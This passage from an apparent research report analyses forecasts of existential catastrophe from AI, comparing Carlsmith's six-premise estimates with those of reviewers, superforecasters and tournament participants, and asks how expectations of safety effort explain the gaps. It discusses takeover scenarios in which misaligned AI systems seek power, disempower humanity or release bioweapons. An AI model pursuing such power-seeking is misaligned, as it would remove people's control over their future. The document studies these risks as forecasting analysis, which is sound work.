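| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | >77% |

Kokotajlo's stated total is about three million times Thorstad's, but the difference probably has little to do with safety effort. Half of the log gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith comes from premise 3, which Thorstad put at 0.1%, and most of the rest comes from premise 5 (own calculation). Thorstad wanted a better argument for *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) still argues that none of the leading defenses establishes a strong enough version of the claim.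 If AI systems don't tend to seek power, people hardly need to work at preventing it.

Wallace's 2% estimate is low mainly because he gave APS systems only a 10% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. Replacing that 10% with Carlsmith's 65% and keeping Wallace's other numbers would raise his estimate to about 11%, more than twice Carlsmith's total (own calculation). So a forecaster with a low overall estimate can still put the risk higher than others do once the technology exists.

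Everyone had seen Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, which probably pulled some of the answers toward his. Aschenbrenner adopted Carlsmith's numbers for premises 2, 3 and 4. Their agreement on those premises is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

### The superforecasters

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that organizes superforecasters, for a larger review. The forecasters first worked alone, filling in nearly the same survey. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. Everyone could make a final update in May 2023. The figure for each question is the median of everyone's last forecast.

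| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
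| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance, about twice his, that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to build. Their optimism about the outcome therefore doesn't come from expecting the technical problem to be easy, with or without decades of research.

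The superforecasters also come close to Carlsmith on the chance of a trillion-dollar AI disaster, putting it at about 10% to his 13.5%. Nearly all of the difference in the products comes from what they expect to happen after the disaster. Carlsmith gives it a 40% chance of growing into permanent disempowerment, and the superforecasters give it 5%. They are also much less sure that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, but this is a question of values, and Carlsmith sees little reason to defer to forecasters on it.

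The superforecasters' stated probability that all six premises come true was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. A group's median combined probability doesn't have to equal that product. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 20% and 90%, another gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But two of the three forecasters put the combined probability at 18%, so the median combined probability is 18%. The same could happen with Carlsmith's premises if some superforecasters were confident that nobody would deploy dangerous systems and others were confident that society could contain them.

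Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about AGI without using the six premises. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying the two suggests a risk of about 2.4% from scenarios where AGI exists by 2070 alone (own calculation, again multiplying medians).

The 6% and the 1% are compatible because the 6% covers another 130 years, applies only if AGI arrives by 2070, and counts catastrophes that don't satisfy all six premises. The superforecasters also seem to have considered AGI a higher bar than an APS system, since they gave APS systems an 80% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. A longer horizon gives people more time to make AI safe but also more opportunities to fail, so readers can infer little from the 6% about how much safety effort the group expected. The 6%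 is still a reason to doubt that the tiny product of the six premises is the group's considered view of AI risk.

### Splitting the gaps by premise

Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the superforecasters'. On a log scale, multiplication becomes addition, so we can divide this gap into a contribution from each premise. Premise 5 accounts for about 65% of the gap on this scale (log 8 / log 25), because Carlsmith's 40% is eight times the superforecasters' 5%.

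The table also compares Kokotajlo with Aschenbrenner, who gave detailed numbers far apart from each other. Kokotajlo's product is about 84 times as high.

| Premise | Share of log gap, Carlsmith and superforecasters | Share of log gap, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | −6% | 25% |
| 2. Incentives | −4% | 3% |
| 3. Hard to align | −12% | 14% |
| 4. $1 trillion damage | 30% | 7% |
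| 5. Disempowerment | 65% | 35% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 27% | 15% |

*Own calculations. The right-hand column does not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.*

Some shares are negative because the superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Those differences alone would have made their estimate about twice his. They offset 22% of the gap, so the positive shares add up to more than 100%.

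Premises 4 and 5 account for about 95% of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. If Carlsmith used the superforecasters' probabilities for those two premises and kept his own for the other four, his estimate would fall from 5.1% to 0.25%. If the superforecasters used his probabilities for the same two, their estimate would rise from 0.2% to 4.3%.

Premises 4 and 5 account for about 43% of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's estimates, measured on a log scale. Their timelines also matter a good deal. Aschenbrenner gave APS systems only a 25% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, while Kokotajlo's median date was around 2030. Giving Kokotajlo Aschenbrenner's numbers for premises 4 and 5 lowers his product from 44% to 6.6%, but the reverse swap raises Aschenbrenner's only from 0.5% to 3.4%. Even if the world handled AI failures as badly as Kokotajlo expects, it would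 still be fairly safe on Aschenbrenner's other assumptions.

These shares describe the products, which can be quite different from the totals people state. Kokotajlo's and Aschenbrenner's stated totals differ by a factor of 130, compared with 84 for their products. Carlsmith's and the superforecasters' stated totals differ by a factor of only 5, compared with 25 for their products. This halves the log gap in the left-hand column, and we don't know which premises the reduction should come from.

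It is also unclear whether each belief belongs to only one premise. The superforecasters gave premise 3 a higher probability than Carlsmith did and premise 4 a much lower one. Perhaps they counted milder alignment problems under premise 3, including ones that developers would usually catch before they caused a trillion dollars of damage. Part of premise 3's −12% and part of premise 4's 30% would then come from the same difference in how the superforecasters and Carlsmith read the question.

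### Beliefs about people and beliefs about AI

The 95% and the 43% are upper bounds on what safety effort contributes through premises 4 and 5, because those premises depend on other things too. One forecaster may give premise 5 a low probability because they expect governments to shut down dangerous systems. Another may think that AI systems could never beat armies, or that *take-off*, the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will be too slow for any one system to get far ahead. Only the first reason is about safety effort, though a slow take-off would give people more time for it.

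In his review, Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4, remarking that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without AI. He was optimistic about what would follow if premise 4 held, because he expected correction to be much easier than Carlsmith did.

Much of this rests on competition. Aschenbrenner compares a misaligned AI system to China. He considers China a badly misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and a huge military, yet other countries keep it in check. A rogue AI system would likewise face many other advanced systems, including some that specialize in defending against hacking. The American and Chinese militaries would have strong reasons to ensure their systems could fight each other, and those systems would have to fail in very similar ways before they could jointly overpower humanity. Little of this competition is safety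 effort. A Chinese military system that resists an American one may help prevent an AI takeover, but it would be built for military purposes.

Aschenbrenner also expects what this report calls effort response. He thinks society is, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. He notes that the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine was suspended over very rare side effects, and that no country in 2020 ran human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. He therefore expects "extraordinary steps" to shut down AI systems that start to go wrong. In one scenario he finds plausible, a frightening warning shot leads to a moratorium on such systems, and people use narrower AI to work on alignment in the meantime.

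His argument about computing power starts from the fact that advanced AI needs large numbers of chips, which are easier to find and destroy than software. A government could therefore intercept chip shipments or fire missiles at data centers. This makes a response more effective, but his argument still relies on a government deciding to respond.

Carlsmith's replies are mostly about effectiveness. He agrees that human caution about new technology would help, but points to gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, as a case where people have been less cautious. He doubts that competition is enough. Humans compete with each other constantly and no single human conquered the chimpanzees, yet chimpanzees have hardly any say in their future. Ordering one misaligned system to fight another also requires the kind of control that people lack. He sees most attempts to restrain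 misaligned systems without solving alignment as temporary fixes at best.

Aschenbrenner's expectation of a strong response also affects premise 6. He reasons that people would fight an AI system with terrible objectives and probably win, so most systems that do take over would have objectives that are only slightly off, such as one that pursues economic growth and neglects opera. That is one reason he gives premise 6 only 50%. Another is that he thinks an AI system's values might be better than ours. Some of the effect of the safety effort he expects therefore falls outside premises 4 and 5, so the 43% is not an upper bound on that effort's total contribution.

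Aschenbrenner also asked how much of the risk comes from problems that a few more decades of technical work could solve, and how much from problems that nobody can do much about. Readers would have learned a lot from the answer about how Carlsmith's estimate depends on effort. Carlsmith agreed that the question was important but said it was outside the scope of his project, which aimed to assess the absolute level of risk.

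### Why pessimists expect a poor response

Soares is unusually explicit about future safety effort. He expects the culture of AI research to be "about as competent around alignment issues" as it was when he wrote, or close enough to make no difference. This is close to a forecast of zero growth in one kind of effort. It belongs under premise 3, so an account of only premises 4 and 5 would miss part of his disagreement with Carlsmith. He thinks people would fail even if alignment weren't extraordinarily hard, provided it took longer than the time between one group building a dangerous system and someone deploying one.

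Soares also expects people to waste their warning shots. He describes COVID-19 as a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and predicts that the world will not even ban gain-of-function research, although its benefits are dubious and only a handful of academics defend it. AI, by contrast, would have enormous business interests behind it.

Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but again pointed to the strong reaction to nuclear accidents. He imagined a rogue AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million people before humans stop it, perhaps by turning off the whole internet. He could readily picture research bans after that and countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing clusters.

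Soares agreed that a sufficiently vivid disaster might be enough to change the outcome. He doesn't expect one, because it would take a system powerful enough to do that much damage but too weak to kill everyone, and he thinks AI may pass through that range very quickly. The two therefore disagree less about the effect of such a disaster than their numbers suggest, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how AI capabilities will develop.

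In the substitution test, Soares's estimate might hardly change if he became convinced that governments would respond superbly to a disaster, because he expects the first disaster to be the last. But unlike the hypothetical Emil, he doesn't think safety effort is useless. He would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070, presumably because people would have longer to prepare. He thinks how well prepared people are when the crisis starts matters more than whether it lasts three months or three years.

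Kokotajlo's review similarly combines pessimism about how adequately civilization would respond with many reasons the world might not get suitable warning shots in the first place. He thought much of other people's optimism depended on, or was correlated with, optimism about warning shots. His 95% for premise 5 reflects these views and his belief that a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage could probably do even more.

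Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate variable. Forecasters could then have estimated how likely a warning is, how likely people are to act on it, and how likely the action is to work. Readers could have told a forecaster who expects no warning from one who expects the world to ignore it. Nanda also thought that Carlsmith's discussion of deployment relied too much on rational weighing of pros and cons, and not enough on bias. On that view, a developer could underestimate a danger even if it had strong selfish reasons to avoid it.

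Without such a variable, reviewers expressed the same hope through different premises. The anonymous engineer expected warning shots and feedback to prevent most trillion-dollar failures, and so assigned 10% to premise 4 and 90% to premise 5. Aschenbrenner assigned 65% and 20%. The products of each reviewer's two numbers are close, at 9% and 13%, although the engineer is hopeful about the period before the disaster and Aschenbrenner about the period after it. The combined probability for premises 4 and 5 is therefore more trustworthy than either probability alone.

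Nobody can make the same separation for the superforecasters' medians of 25% and 5%. Many of them also wrote reviews, but the medians come without reasons. Carlsmith read the reviews and was not much moved by the arguments. He suspects that a lot depends on how people weigh considerations that both sides already know about, and that good forecasters may have their biggest advantage in this weighing. If so, even a complete list of the superforecasters' reasons would not show how much of the 5% is due to safety effort.

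### Whether multiplying premises makes the total too low

Soares's more basic complaint about these numbers is that dividing an argument into many steps can lower the total simply because people don't like to sound certain. He calls this mistake the *multi-stage fallacy*. Giving each step about 50% results in a total of about 1.6% with six steps and 12.5% with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between those figures, and Soares worries that it reflects the method more than the evidence.

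Soares recommends letting the later probabilities become extreme. If the first few steps of a predicted disaster have all come true, whoever predicted them probably understood something about the world, and a common cause may be driving all the steps, so one should be much more confident about the rest. Soares suspected that he had not done this enough himself. His quick estimates were 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he thought his real probability was higher than either.

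Some other reviewers had similar trouble. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%, citing the same worry. Garfinkel, commenting on Carlsmith's collection of reviews, said he was surprised that his own numbers implied only 0.4%, since he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that having many steps had biased his answer downward, even if the argument really does have many steps.

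This evidence is modest. Most reviewers' stated totals match the product of their probabilities for the premises, but that doesn't show that the method is sound, because some reviewers calculated one from the other. Lifland, for instance, wrote out the multiplication as his answer.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many separate things to happen. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should get a tiny probability, and multiplying to get it is not a fallacy. So besides counting the steps, one has to ask whether they are distinct. He thinks the basic argument for AI catastrophe needs at least three parts: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die. Reasonable people can be unsure about each of these for different reasons.

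Carlsmith had also tried stating the argument positively, as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, but Soares thought this just moved the bias. If any one of six things can save humanity and each has a 50% chance, the chance of survival comes out at 63 in 64. Soares suggested listing the requirements for survival instead. Perhaps humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Giving these illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which aren't Soares's own estimates, puts the chance of survival at only 22.5%. Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but replied that people might not need all three to survive, since a research community that isn't very competent could still solve an easy version of the problem.

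Lifland also thinks Carlsmith's framing encourages readers to ask whether particular AI systems will disempower humanity, when they should ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system. That state is much harder to reach if the number of people able to build such systems keeps growing. Lifland compares this to a board game, where players aim for positions that make winning likely instead of just trying not to lose. Carlsmith agreed that such a state is important, but thought estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other subjects, such as humans misusing AI that works as intended.

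Lifland's version is directly relevant to safety effort because a forecaster who considers only the first crisis may count a temporary emergency response as a permanent solution.

Safety effort may also be one of the common causes Soares has in mind. Carlsmith named "general civilizational incompetence" as one of the main candidates for what links the premises. One failure would then be evidence that the next is more likely, as in the earlier two-step example. Carlsmith told Soares he had been considering revising his probability for premise 5 because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had assumed.

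But Carlsmith pointed out that the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection to when AI arrives or how well civilization responds. A forecaster who raised every later probability just because the earlier premises had come true would make the opposite mistake.

The superforecasters' 1% is higher than the product of their medians, which is consistent with Soares's objection, but the effect shown in the medians example above could explain the difference just as well. If the whole difference belonged in premise 5, the group's real probability for that premise would be about 24% instead of 5%. Premise 5 would then account for about 31% of the log gap with Carlsmith, and premise 4 for about 58% (own calculations). Together they would still account for about 90%, which is again an upper bound on what safety effort contributes through those two premises.

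## The 2022 forecasting tournament and the reasons its participants gave

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to the end of October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants made forecasts about threats from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and also had to argue in writing. The superforecasters who later reviewed Carlsmith's premises left medians without reasons. The tournament's results appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2025.

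About half the participants were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts who worked on these threats at universities, research labs or think tanks. (A post that Hadshar wrote with the institute gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its results include AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so the two figures are probably the wrong way round.)

### Stages and incentives

Participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), superforecasters and experts then joined separate groups. The organizers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. The tournament had 59 questions, many of them about several dates.

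Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward the forecasters, so the institute used *reciprocal scoring* for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. The more accurately they predicted those forecasts, the higher they scored. The institute also gave prizes for good written arguments.

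This method does little to encourage original thinking about safety effort. A participant who believed everyone else was ignoring future regulation would have scored best by predicting forecasts that ignored it.

People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% for the five AI experts and 0.088% for the 16 superforecasters, both far below the medians of their full groups. Hadshar warns against giving this pattern too much weight. Superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only show that they belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

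### What participants had to estimate

For the main AI question, participants estimated the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For 2100, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A second question was about catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The medians were 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. Only about 30 AI experts answered each question.

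The main question contains no assumption about future laws, research or caution, so the answers are headline estimates. Nothing in it reminds participants to think about safety effort, either.

The definitions also make the answers harder to interpret. Carlsmith's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which AI systems permanently take control and leave most people alive. The tournament would count that outcome as neither extinction nor catastrophe, so a participant could expect safety work to fail completely and still give a low estimate.

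The organizers did specify a level of effort in one of their surveys. They asked participants to imagine that nobody, public or private, was spending anything to avoid catastrophic risks, and to say how they would divide $50 billion among the different threats. Two other questions were about adding $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers to existing efforts.

Both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, before and after the tournament, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first when dividing the $50 billion in the final survey. Hadshar suggests that participants thought AI was underfunded compared with what the world already spends on other threats.

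The superforecasters preferred to give AI safety work the most additional money, even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. This suggests that they didn't consider more safety work futile, despite their low estimates of AI risk. It is weak evidence, though, because participants had to divide the money among the listed topics and may have thought it would achieve little on any of them.

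### Safety effort in the written arguments

Each team wrote a *rationale*, a summary of its members' arguments. Many of these arguments concern safety effort. The table below pairs opposing arguments from Hadshar's collection of the rationales. The last column is this report's own classification.

| Argument for a lower estimate | Argument for a higher estimate | Main belief involved |
|---|---|---|
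| AI safety is a popular field and will keep growing | Safety research is falling behind AI capabilities | Growth |
| Regulation will develop if AI becomes a risk | Regulation is impossible, or people will dismiss such a strange threat | Response |
| People will keep AI away from nuclear weapons and other critical systems | People will hand over such systems because AI is faster and more efficient | Growth in caution |
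| Fail-safes, or other AI systems, will keep AI under control | There may be few chances to try again if the first attempt at safety fails | Effectiveness |
| Humans and their militaries will fight back | Humans may not react quickly enough | Response and effectiveness |

The clearest statement about how people would respond to AI risk comes from one team, which reported that its optimists mostly thought "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". Like Rosa in the earlier example, they expected people to put in effort where it was needed. The team's pessimists did not seem to think regulation was possible, according to the same report. Neither side explained what would alert governments or how much time they would need to act, at least in the passages Hadshar quotes.

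On growth in safety effort, one team argued that interest in AI safety made breakthroughs more likely, and that people tend to underestimate defense when they have no past cases to guide them. Another team cited a forecasting competition run by the company Hypermind, in which forecasters had underestimated AI progress on most benchmarks (standard tests of ability) but overestimated it on the only one with some connection to safety. The team called this an isolated data point, but few other arguments about safety progress in the rationales used a measurement.

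Teams disagreed sharply about whether people would trust AI with weapons. One team saw no reason to give AI any control over nuclear weapons, because a nuclear exchange is slow enough that faster decisions wouldn't help. Another pointed out that militaries want to respond more quickly to a suspected nuclear attack, so they might give AI a larger role.

Arguments about safety effort were less prominent than arguments about technology. Hadshar's two core topics are whether sufficiently advanced AI will arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. Most of the arguments about safety effort appear under two of the other four topics, which are whether AI will be misaligned and whether humans will give it power. By a generous count made for this report, 12 of the roughly 33 arguments in the collection concern safety effort.

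Hadshar quotes seven teams on how hard it would be to reach and kill nearly everyone, and one of them called this perhaps the most common argument against extinction. Teams pointed to uncontacted tribes, the two million inhabitants of the Sahara, and villages in Papua New Guinea that would pose no threat to an AI system. Only two teams are quoted on law or regulation, and only one is quoted as expecting the safety field to keep growing. These counts depend on which passages Hadshar chose, so they are a rough guide to how often each subject came up.

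The rationales also don't show whether experts or superforecasters held a given belief. They usually attribute arguments to "optimists" or to members with lower forecasts, and by the later stages each team included both groups. Even the team that split over regulation may not have divided by group.

### Do the more popular arguments explain the gap?

The difficulty of killing everyone may lower both groups' estimates, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap between them. It matters much more for extinction than for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity, so if it were the main source of disagreement, the groups would be much closer on catastrophe. The experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. On a log scale, the gap for catastrophe was about 84% as large as the gap for extinction (own calculation). This comparison doesn't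 fully rule out the explanation, because one team argued that even killing 10% would be a serious logistical problem.

Timelines are easier to test because, after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to estimate the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. Among those who answered this survey, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' fell from about nine to six, so 82% of the gap on a log scale remained (own calculation).

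However, the tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question, as Hadshar quotes it, was about "human extinction" with no cause given. The survey answers of 1% and 6% match the two groups' tournament medians for extinction from *any* cause. Some of the apparent increase could therefore come from participants adding nuclear war and pandemics, which makes the test of timelines less reliable than it first appears.

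Even if neither logistics nor timelines explains most of the gap, the forecasts about other dangers are a reason not to attribute the rest to safety effort.

### A difference that extends beyond AI

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, reports that experts predicted higher chances of disaster than superforecasters in most categories of risk. An expected increase in AI safety work would not explain the gap in the other categories, so it is probably not the only reason superforecasters were less worried about AI.

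The size of this general difference is harder to establish. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an 80,000 Hours interview with one of the researchers behind the tournament, gives median estimates for extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. AI risk makes up a large part of both figures, so subtracting it would give a fairer comparison.

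| Extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| From any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.0 |
| Any cause minus AI (own calculation) | 3% | 0.62% | 4.8 |

If the experts were 4.8 times as pessimistic as the superforecasters about every threat, that general difference would account for about 76% of the gap between the two groups' AI estimates on a log scale. Everything specific to AI, including timelines, alignment and AI safety effort, would have to explain only the remaining factor of 1.6 (own calculations).

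The 76% is much too precise to rely on. The 3% for AI comes from AI experts, while the 6% comes from experts across all the threats. The difference between two medians also generally isn't the median difference. The superforecasters' separate medians for nuclear war (0.074%), pathogens (0.012%) and natural disasters such as asteroids (0.0043%) add up to about 0.09%, only a seventh of the 0.62% in the table. Either they saw considerable risk from causes that had no separate question, or the two sets of answers are inconsistent. Karger cautions that researchers don't yet know how to elicit good forecasts of very unlikely events.

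Superforecasters were also more likely to answer that extinction was impossible, which is another sign of a general difference. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions* shows that they gave 25 of the 31 forecasts of exactly zero across four extinction questions (totals calculated for this report), although they were only slightly more than half of the participants. The same few people may have answered zero several times, and so few answers hardly affect a median. But expecting strong regulation could never justify a forecast of zero, though it might justify a very low one.

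One possible cause of the general difference is that people who already consider a threat serious are more likely to become experts on it. A reader commenting on Hadshar's post cited the tournament report's finding that 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community in which concern about extinction is common. The same reader suspected that experts had stayed close to the earlier estimates of AI risk in the background materials, four of which were exactly 5%.

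Expectations about safety effort could still play a role. Someone who believes that governments usually act in time will expect them to control pathogens, prevent nuclear war and regulate AI, and so will worry less about all three. This belief is about human effort, but it will look like a general difference between forecasters. The comparison across risks therefore counts against a large role for expectations about *AI safety in particular*, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from trust in people's ability to respond to danger of any kind.

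### How carefully participants considered the question

In comments under Hadshar's post, some participants were unimpressed by the discussions. One, whom the organizers had apparently counted as a superforecaster, said they weren't one and that only about a third of their group had joined in the debate. Another remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and somebody forecasting that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live, and hoped the organizers had filtered out such answers. A third had a better experience and thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

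Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the organizers had spread the debate too thinly by asking each person to concentrate on at least 15 questions and encouraging them to consider more. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but he felt discussion had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. He would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters thought recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

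These anecdotes come from a few people who chose to comment, and a few absurd answers don't move a median much. Sparse discussion is a bigger problem for interpreting the rationales. If hardly anyone in a group was talking, an argument about regulation may be missing only because nobody got around to raising it. The 0.38% estimate could then include a vague expectation that somebody would deal with the problem, or no such expectation.

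Another participant estimated that about an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's method with their own numbers. Those forecasters had at least considered whether society could prevent or contain an AI disaster, since premises 4 and 5 require doing so.

All of these forecasts predate ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. According to an Astral Codex Ten passage that another reader quoted under Hadshar's post, the institute called back a few participants in May 2023, and most had not changed their minds.

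### What the 2025 accuracy check can show

By September 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so.

| AI result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
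|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. This is a good reason to trust the superforecasters less about how fast AI will improve. But even the experts considered most of these outcomes unlikely, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither did better than a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue.

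Faster progress leaves less time for the gradual growth in safety research that Carlsmith counted on. But it can also frighten governments into acting earlier, which should reassure forecasters who expected a strong response. The test scores alone can't show which effect is larger.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, for AI or anything else, so trusting the most accurate forecasters would not settle the matter. A reader of Hadshar's post argued that superforecasters deserve extra trust because extinction by AI would involve a struggle between humans and machines, and predicting that struggle is partly a matter of geopolitics. The institute's finding offers no evidence for this argument, though it may be correct.

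None of the short-term topics the institute lists measures AI safety effort or policy. The resolved questions concern bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, and AI progress, including benchmark scores. The AI questions due to resolve in 2030 include whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, the share of the economy that comes from software, and American spending on computer research, which could rise without any of the increase going to safety.

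Climate technology is probably the nearest substitute, because people develop it partly to avert a danger. Participants overestimated its progress. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also greatly underestimated the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, and the experts were again further off.

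In the only resolved cases that resemble safety effort, both groups overestimated how much people would achieve, and the group more worried about AI overestimated it more. Those cases were two climate technologies, which are a poor guide to AI regulation because regulation doesn't depend on the price of equipment.

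## What skeptical and concerned forecasters expected society to do

In the 2022 tournament, participants could choose whether to discuss regulation. The follow-up study in April and May 2023 asked for numerical estimates of how likely various safety measures were by 2030, and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if they came about. Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to find out why people who had argued for months still disagreed so much about AI. Their data can be used to try the substitution test on real beliefs.

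All eleven skeptics had taken part in the tournament and put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and nine of them were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The organizers wanted people who disagreed strongly and could explain why, so the medians below may not hold for superforecasters or AI researchers in general.

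The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The participants then spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

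For each question, participants estimated the chance that an event would happen and the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 if it did. The organizers used these numbers and each participant's overall risk estimate to calculate the risk if the event didn't happen. One concerned participant, for example, put the overall risk at 22.9%, the chance of an event at 31.5%, and the risk if it happened at 30.5%. Together, these estimates imply a risk of 19.4% if it didn't happen.

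An article about the study, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

### What moved the estimates

During the study, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were beginning to react. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and none raised theirs.

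| Before | After | Reason the participant gave |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without causing extinction |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made coordination and a slowdown more likely (part of the reason) |
| 25% | 20% | People were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* arrived looked less bleak than expected |
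| 21% | 18% | Regulation had not really been part of the original estimate |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Three of the six participants pointed to what people were doing or would do about AI, and each had treated safety effort differently in the original estimate. The participant at 25% already had "fairly high" expectations of how people would react, and the actual reaction exceeded them. The participant at 21%, mentioned in the first section, had come to think it somewhat likely that at least the EU and the US would adopt rules that meaningfully reduce the risk. The participant at 60% had listed the chance of coordination and a slowdown among other considerations, and halved the estimate partly because that chance had improved.

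This is unusually direct evidence of how forecasters account for safety effort, because they are describing what went into their own numbers. The forecaster who estimated 25% assumed a fairly strong reaction to AI risk, while the one who estimated 21% assumed hardly any regulation, so the same news should affect their estimates differently. A modest AI law would have given the second forecaster a reason to change their estimate, but the first might have left theirs alone because they already expected roughly that.

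The three participants who cited policy account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's estimates fell in total. But 30 of those 38 points come from one participant, who halved their estimate and attributed only part of the change to policy. Policy's effect on the median is clearer. The participant who went from 25% to 20% held the median estimate both before and after, and the median would have stayed at 25% if the three who cited policy had kept their original estimates (own calculations).

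The skeptics' median also rose because one person went from 0.10% to 0.12%, citing uncertainty about how AI would develop and the possibility that AI might become so useful that people would be less likely to regulate it or keep it out of dangerous settings. Another skeptic lowered an estimate because new restrictions looked "increasingly likely by the day" and would make the technology stagnate. The skeptics' very low estimates therefore also reflect expectations about safety effort.

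The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed by 20% when measured in percentage points and by 7% on a log scale (own calculations). Neither group had persuaded the other of much, and the most visible cause of the narrowing was the news.

### What each group expected by 2030

The table gives each group's median probability for six events. The first five are forms of safety effort, and the sixth is a success that such effort might achieve.

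| Event by 2030 | What would count | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
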